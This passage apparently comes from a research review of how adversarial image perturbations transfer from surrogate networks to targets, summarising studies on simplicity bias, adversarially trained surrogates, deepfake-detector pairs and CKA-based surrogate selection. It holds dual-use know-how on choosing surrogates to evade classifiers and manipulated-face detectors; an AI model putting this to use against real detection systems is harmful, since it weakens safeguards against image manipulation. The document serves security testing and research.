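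A property of the surrogate can also matter more for transfer than its resemblance to the target. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly a surrogate favoured simple functions and left the target at its original setting. It used a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 from CLIP, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and generated 5,000 altered images with each surrogate. Images from the surrogate with the strongest preference for simplicity transferred best, ahead of those from the surrogate whose setting matched the target's.

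*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about adversarial training. Attacks built on surrogates trained to resist attacks transferred consistently better to a wide range of networks, apparently because their perturbations disturb more general features. Attacks built on ordinary surrogates worked well mainly against networks closely related to the surrogate, which the paper attributes to similar feature extractors.

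Mamede and colleagues compared networks by origin rather than measured similarity, using 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors for manipulated faces. Sharing a broad family, convolutional or transformer, raised attack success by only 4 points under AutoAttack and 7 under the attack that uses random transformations. Sharing the exact backbone or the pretraining raised it more. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks keep some sensitivities to the input from their pretraining even after further training. Networks with the same pretraining would then respond similarly to pixel changes, but this explanation is untested because they measured neither gradients nor features.

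Their results also show that success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. The average success rates on other networks were 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack. Choosing the best surrogate and attack for each image raised the rate to 64.5%, even without surrogates that had the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images. Networks with little obvious in common can therefore share many weaknesses, though a single surrogate reveals only some of them. An attacker would need feedback from the target to choose the best surrogate and attack for each image.

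*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) nevertheless recommends using CKA to choose at least three surrogates for security tests, including one very similar to the target and one very different from it. Klause and Bunzel's results give little reason to expect the similar one to produce more dangerous attacks, but using both guards against relying on a single poor surrogate. Other researchers have linked transfer to gradient similarity and network smoothness, according to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). Comparing gradients with respect to the pixels is more relevant to DR, since it measures how networks respond to small changes in the image and doesn't depend on how they arrange their features.
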